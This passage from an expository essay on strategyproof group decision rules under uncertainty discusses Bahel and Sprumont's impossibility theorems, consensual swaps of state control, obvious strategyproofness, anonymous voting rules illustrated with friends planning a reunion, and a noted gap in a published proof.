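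The cake example fits this model. Suppose Alice starts with control if the cake is red and Bob if it is green, and they swap if both want to. Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, so they keep their states and each expects a utility of 27, the full value of their bet. Under the rule that adds up each person's own expected utility, Alice could raise her expected utility from 27 to 29 by claiming to be only 50% sure. Under the swap rule, the same claim gains her nothing. But to keep reports honest, the swap rule gives up the option of splitting the cake. If both thought the colours about equally likely, each would expect about 15, although an even split would give each 20.

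### The clash with efficiency

A strategyproof rule that is also ex ante efficient must therefore be dictatorial, meaning that it chooses one person's favourite in every state. Under any other strategyproof and unanimous rule, there are cases where some people like site a best, the others like site c best, and the rule chooses a in some states and c in others. If everyone values b at almost 1, they would all prefer b in every state.

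This affects all three welfare rules. If everyone has a positive weight, the first rule, which judges each person's interests by their own beliefs, is ex ante efficient and so can't be strategyproof. Without payments, no redesign could remove Alice's reason to lie and keep the rule efficient.

The second rule, which uses a pooled belief, isn't strategyproof, even though it doesn't guarantee ex ante efficiency. When every act is available, it chooses the outcome with the highest total utility in each state, so the pooled belief doesn't affect the choice. In the example it would choose b, which the theorem rules out.

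The third rule counts agreement only when a shared belief could support it. Ann and Bob's agreement on b qualifies, because they prefer b to (a, c) by their own beliefs and would also both prefer it if they both believed the race was even. An assistant that never chose a plan that was dominated in this sense would always respect unanimity, so it too would have to be a dictatorship to be strategyproof.

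The welfare loss can be large. In the example, b has a total value of 1.98, while a and c each total 1. The average loss may be much smaller. Suppose two people rank three sites independently at random, value their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and are equally likely to value the middle site at anything in between. Choosing one person's favourite gives an average total of 1.5, and choosing the best site for the pair gives about 1.64, so the honest rule loses about 8%. Real groups may lose more or less, depending on how often their members share a good second choice.

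### What the swaps are worth

Bahel and Sprumont also calculate how much the consensual rule adds to the constant one. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the probabilities that Ann and Bob give to horse 1, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ the values they put on each other's favourite site. They swap when $\pi_A$ is below one half and $\pi_B$ is above it, and their total gain is then

$$(1-2\pi_A)(1-v_A) + (2\pi_B-1)(1-v_B)$$

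With the numbers in the table, this is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60.

To find an average gain, Bahel and Sprumont assume that Bob's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that Ann's depends on it by a simple formula. They conclude that the expected gain is zero unless the two beliefs are negatively correlated, which is true under their formula but not in general. For example, if the two probabilities are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Ann and Bob swap a quarter of the time, and the average gain is 0.15 when each values the other's favourite at 0.4.

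But this gain is only a bet, like the one on the cake. Whichever horse wins, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0.4, with or without the swap, so someone who rejects spurious unanimity would see no benefit in the swap.

### When the options depend on the state

Some outcomes are often available only in certain states. Suppose engineers are still studying the airport sites. In state 1 they will find that a, b and c are usable, and in state 2 they will find that a, b and d are usable. Ann again controls the state she says is more likely, and Bob controls the other.

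Ann ranks the sites d, b, a, c and thinks state 1 is likelier. Bob's favourite is b. If Ann is honest, she controls state 1, where she can't have d, so she chooses b. Bob chooses b in state 2, which gives (b, b). If she claims that state 2 is likelier, she controls that state and chooses d, while Bob chooses b in state 1. This gives (b, d), which is better for her however unlikely she thinks state 2 is. The consensual rule has the same problem. If Ann starts with state 1 and Bob also thinks state 1 is likelier, her false report causes a swap that gives her (b, d).

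Under Bahel and Sprumont's second theorem, beliefs can therefore affect control only among states with exactly the same options. If no two states have the same options, the rule must ignore beliefs and assign every state in advance.

Some real uncertainty still qualifies. Suppose site d is usable only if the engineers and the lawyers both approve it. Their decisions give four possible states, and in three of them the choice is between a, b and c. Councillors can choose or swap control of those three states according to their beliefs, but someone must control the fourth state, where both groups approve d, from the start.

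The theorems also apply to a series of decisions, with dates in place of states and the importance of each date in place of its probability. In Bahel and Sprumont's example, colleagues choose a day for each of six weekly meetings. Two people could swap control of their weeks if each cares more about the other's. If Friday of the first week is a holiday, that week offers different options from the others, so the designer must decide in advance who controls it. These rules need no statistics about what people want, unlike a system that limits how many decisions each person may call important.

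### One plan for every state

Many real decisions, such as the couple's fire insurance and the sea wall, fall outside this model because the group can't choose separately for each state. Bahel and Sprumont leave such problems open and expect the answer to depend on the details of each one.

For the sea wall, the answer follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the only plans are to build or not to build, majority vote is strategyproof. Suppose restoring the dunes is a third option. People may then rank the three plans in any order, whatever they believe about floods, because each plan has its own outcome in a flood and another in dry weather, and people may value these outcomes in any way.

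Asking for probabilities separately doesn't help. Suppose two of Ana's possible reports ranked the plans the same way but led the assistant to choose different plans. She would send the one that led to the plan she ranked higher, whichever report was true. A strategyproof rule can therefore use only the rankings, and if all three plans can win, it must be dictatorial.

The landowners could bring their decision back into the model by tying it to a horse race. If nobody thinks the race is related to the weather, the three plans can take the place of the airport sites. Each person's utility for a plan is the utility they expect from it, given their own beliefs about floods. Ana could then choose the plan if horse 1 wins, and Ben could choose if horse 2 wins. This shares power while keeping reports honest, but the result still has to be somebody's favourite plan.

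Another assumption is that a site has the same value to a person in every state. Without it, Ann would want to control the state in which Bob's favourite would hurt her most. That state depends on the site Bob names, so her best report would depend on his. Bahel and Sprumont note that if values can vary with the state without restriction, only constant assignments are strategyproof.

### Seeing that honesty is best

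People may lie under a strategyproof rule because they don't see that honesty is best. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if, whenever someone has to act, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of a lie.

Even the constant rule fails this test. Suppose Ann values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, and thinks the race is even. If she honestly names a and Bob names c, she gets 0.5. If she falsely names b and Bob names a, she gets 0.95. Naming a is better for her whichever site Bob names, but to see this she has to compare her options separately for each of his choices. If Bob chose first and Ann knew his choice, her best choice would be obvious, but then Bob would have the same difficulty.

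Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, prove that dictatorship is the only unanimous rule in Bahel and Sprumont's main model that is obviously strategy-proof. The experiment in which students made more false reports after seeing their incentives suggests that the difficulty could matter in practice.

### Treating everyone alike

A rule is *anonymous* if its outcome doesn't depend on who sent which report. The constant rule isn't anonymous, because its outcome would change from (a, b) to (b, a) if Ann and Bob exchanged all their preferences. When the odds are known, drawing a ballot at random is anonymous and strategyproof. When people judge the odds for themselves, no rule can be anonymous, strategyproof and unanimous.

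Bahel illustrates the problem with ten friends who are planning a reunion before they know the weather. On a cloudy day they can go to the beach, visit an amusement park, watch films or play volleyball. On a sunny day they can also skydive. In rain, snow or wind, they can only watch films or play volleyball.

No rule can meet all three conditions. To see why, suppose everyone is almost certain of sun. They then care about little except the activity for a sunny day, and they may rank the five activities in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an anonymous and strategyproof rule can choose between at most two of them, but unanimity requires that any of the five can win.

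Bahel therefore weakens unanimity. The designer may limit which activities can win in each kind of weather, and the rule has to follow the friends' shared favourite only if those limits allow it. He proves that every anonymous and strategyproof rule that meets this condition divides the states into groups. In each group, the rule either fixes the outcome in advance or lets people decide between two outcomes by one of four methods.

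A *simple* factor is an ordinary vote with a threshold, and its result doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. On a cloudy or sunny day, the friends go to the beach if at least six of them prefer it to the park, and otherwise they go to the park.

A *quasi-dictatorial* factor uses the beliefs of a person whose taste nobody else shares. In rain, snow or wind, the friends watch films if at least two of them prefer films, and play volleyball if nobody does. If exactly one person prefers films, the group watches films in whichever of the three that person says is most likely, and plays volleyball in the other two. The film fan wants the best chance of a film, so they answer honestly. A volleyball fan who pretended to prefer films could only add to the kinds of weather in which the group watches films. The rule is anonymous because anyone could be the only film fan.

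A *dyadic* factor lets people split the states between two outcomes when opinion is divided. If at least seven friends prefer the beach, they go there in sun or cloud, and if at most three do, they go to the park in both. If four, five or six prefer the beach, all ten vote on whether to go to the beach in cloud and the park in sun, or the reverse. The first plan needs six votes. Each person votes for the plan that gives them their favourite activity in the weather they think more likely. The votes of beach fans and park fans must count equally, or people could gain voting weight by lying about which activity they prefer.

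An *iso-filtering* factor changes which states are open to a vote as support for one activity grows.

| Friends who prefer films | What happens in rain, snow and wind |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | volleyball in all three |
| 4 | films only in snow if at least one volleyball fan thinks rain likelier than snow, otherwise films only in rain |
| 5 | films in rain and snow if at least one film fan thinks rain likelier than wind, otherwise films in snow and wind |
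| 6 to 10 | films in all three |

Letting one person's belief settle the matter keeps people honest about their tastes. Suppose instead that, with four film fans, a majority vote decided whether the group watched films in rain or in snow, and rain won. A volleyball fan who was almost sure of rain could then claim to prefer films. With five reported film fans, the group might watch films only in snow and wind, which is better for the liar. Under the actual rule, one volleyball fan who thinks rain likelier than snow can stop the group from choosing films in rain, so that fan has no need to lie.

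Bahel also states that the members of a group cannot all gain by lying together under these rules. This is wrong when a rule combines separate votes. Suppose the beach and films each need six votes and have five. One friend wants the beach and volleyball and is almost sure of sun or cloud. Another wants the park and films and is almost sure of rain, snow or wind. If both vote for the beach and films, those options win, and both friends expect to be better off.

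These rules need no information about what people are likely to want, but the designer has to choose the two options for each group of states. If the options for sunny weather are the beach and the park, the friends can't go skydiving in the sun even if all ten would like that best. The thresholds can also let a minority decide, as in the quasi-dictatorial example, where two film fans overrule eight volleyball fans.

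### Compromises chosen in advance

A designer who gives up unanimity can also include a compromise among the options. Bahel and Sprumont point out that people can vote between two acts fixed in advance, or hold a separate vote of this kind for each group of states. For example, Ann and Bob could get b in both states unless they both prefer (a, c). This rule is strategyproof and gives them b when both value it at 0.99, but they can't get a in both states even if it is the favourite of both.

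In *Compromise and strategyproof social choice under uncertainty*, Pianella (2020) considers two people, three outcomes and two states, and looks for all the strategyproof rules that compromise in certain cases.

The vote between b and (a, c) also shows a gap in the published proof of the first theorem. In their online appendix, Bahel and Sprumont use only strategyproofness to argue that if people's beliefs stay the same, the chosen act can depend only on how they rank the outcomes. But the vote is strategyproof, and its result can depend on whether Ann values b at 0.99 or 0.1, even though she ranks it second in both cases. So this step also needs unanimity. The theorem may still be true, because the vote isn't unanimous, and Hylland's theorem for known odds supports the same conclusion when everyone has the same beliefs. However, Pianella relies on the same step for rules that aren't unanimous,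 so his list of rules may be incomplete.

### Settling for honesty on average

A designer could instead ask only for Bayesian incentive compatibility. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) studies voters who have private signals about the state and belong to two types, which want opposite decisions in the same state. It seeks a mechanism that reaches the decision the majority would want if fully informed, in an equilibrium where no group of voters can gain by jointly changing their reports. The paper proves that below a certain threshold, no reasonable mechanism can do this. So a weaker standard of honesty doesn't always make the problem solvable, at least when the mechanism must also withstand coordinated reports.
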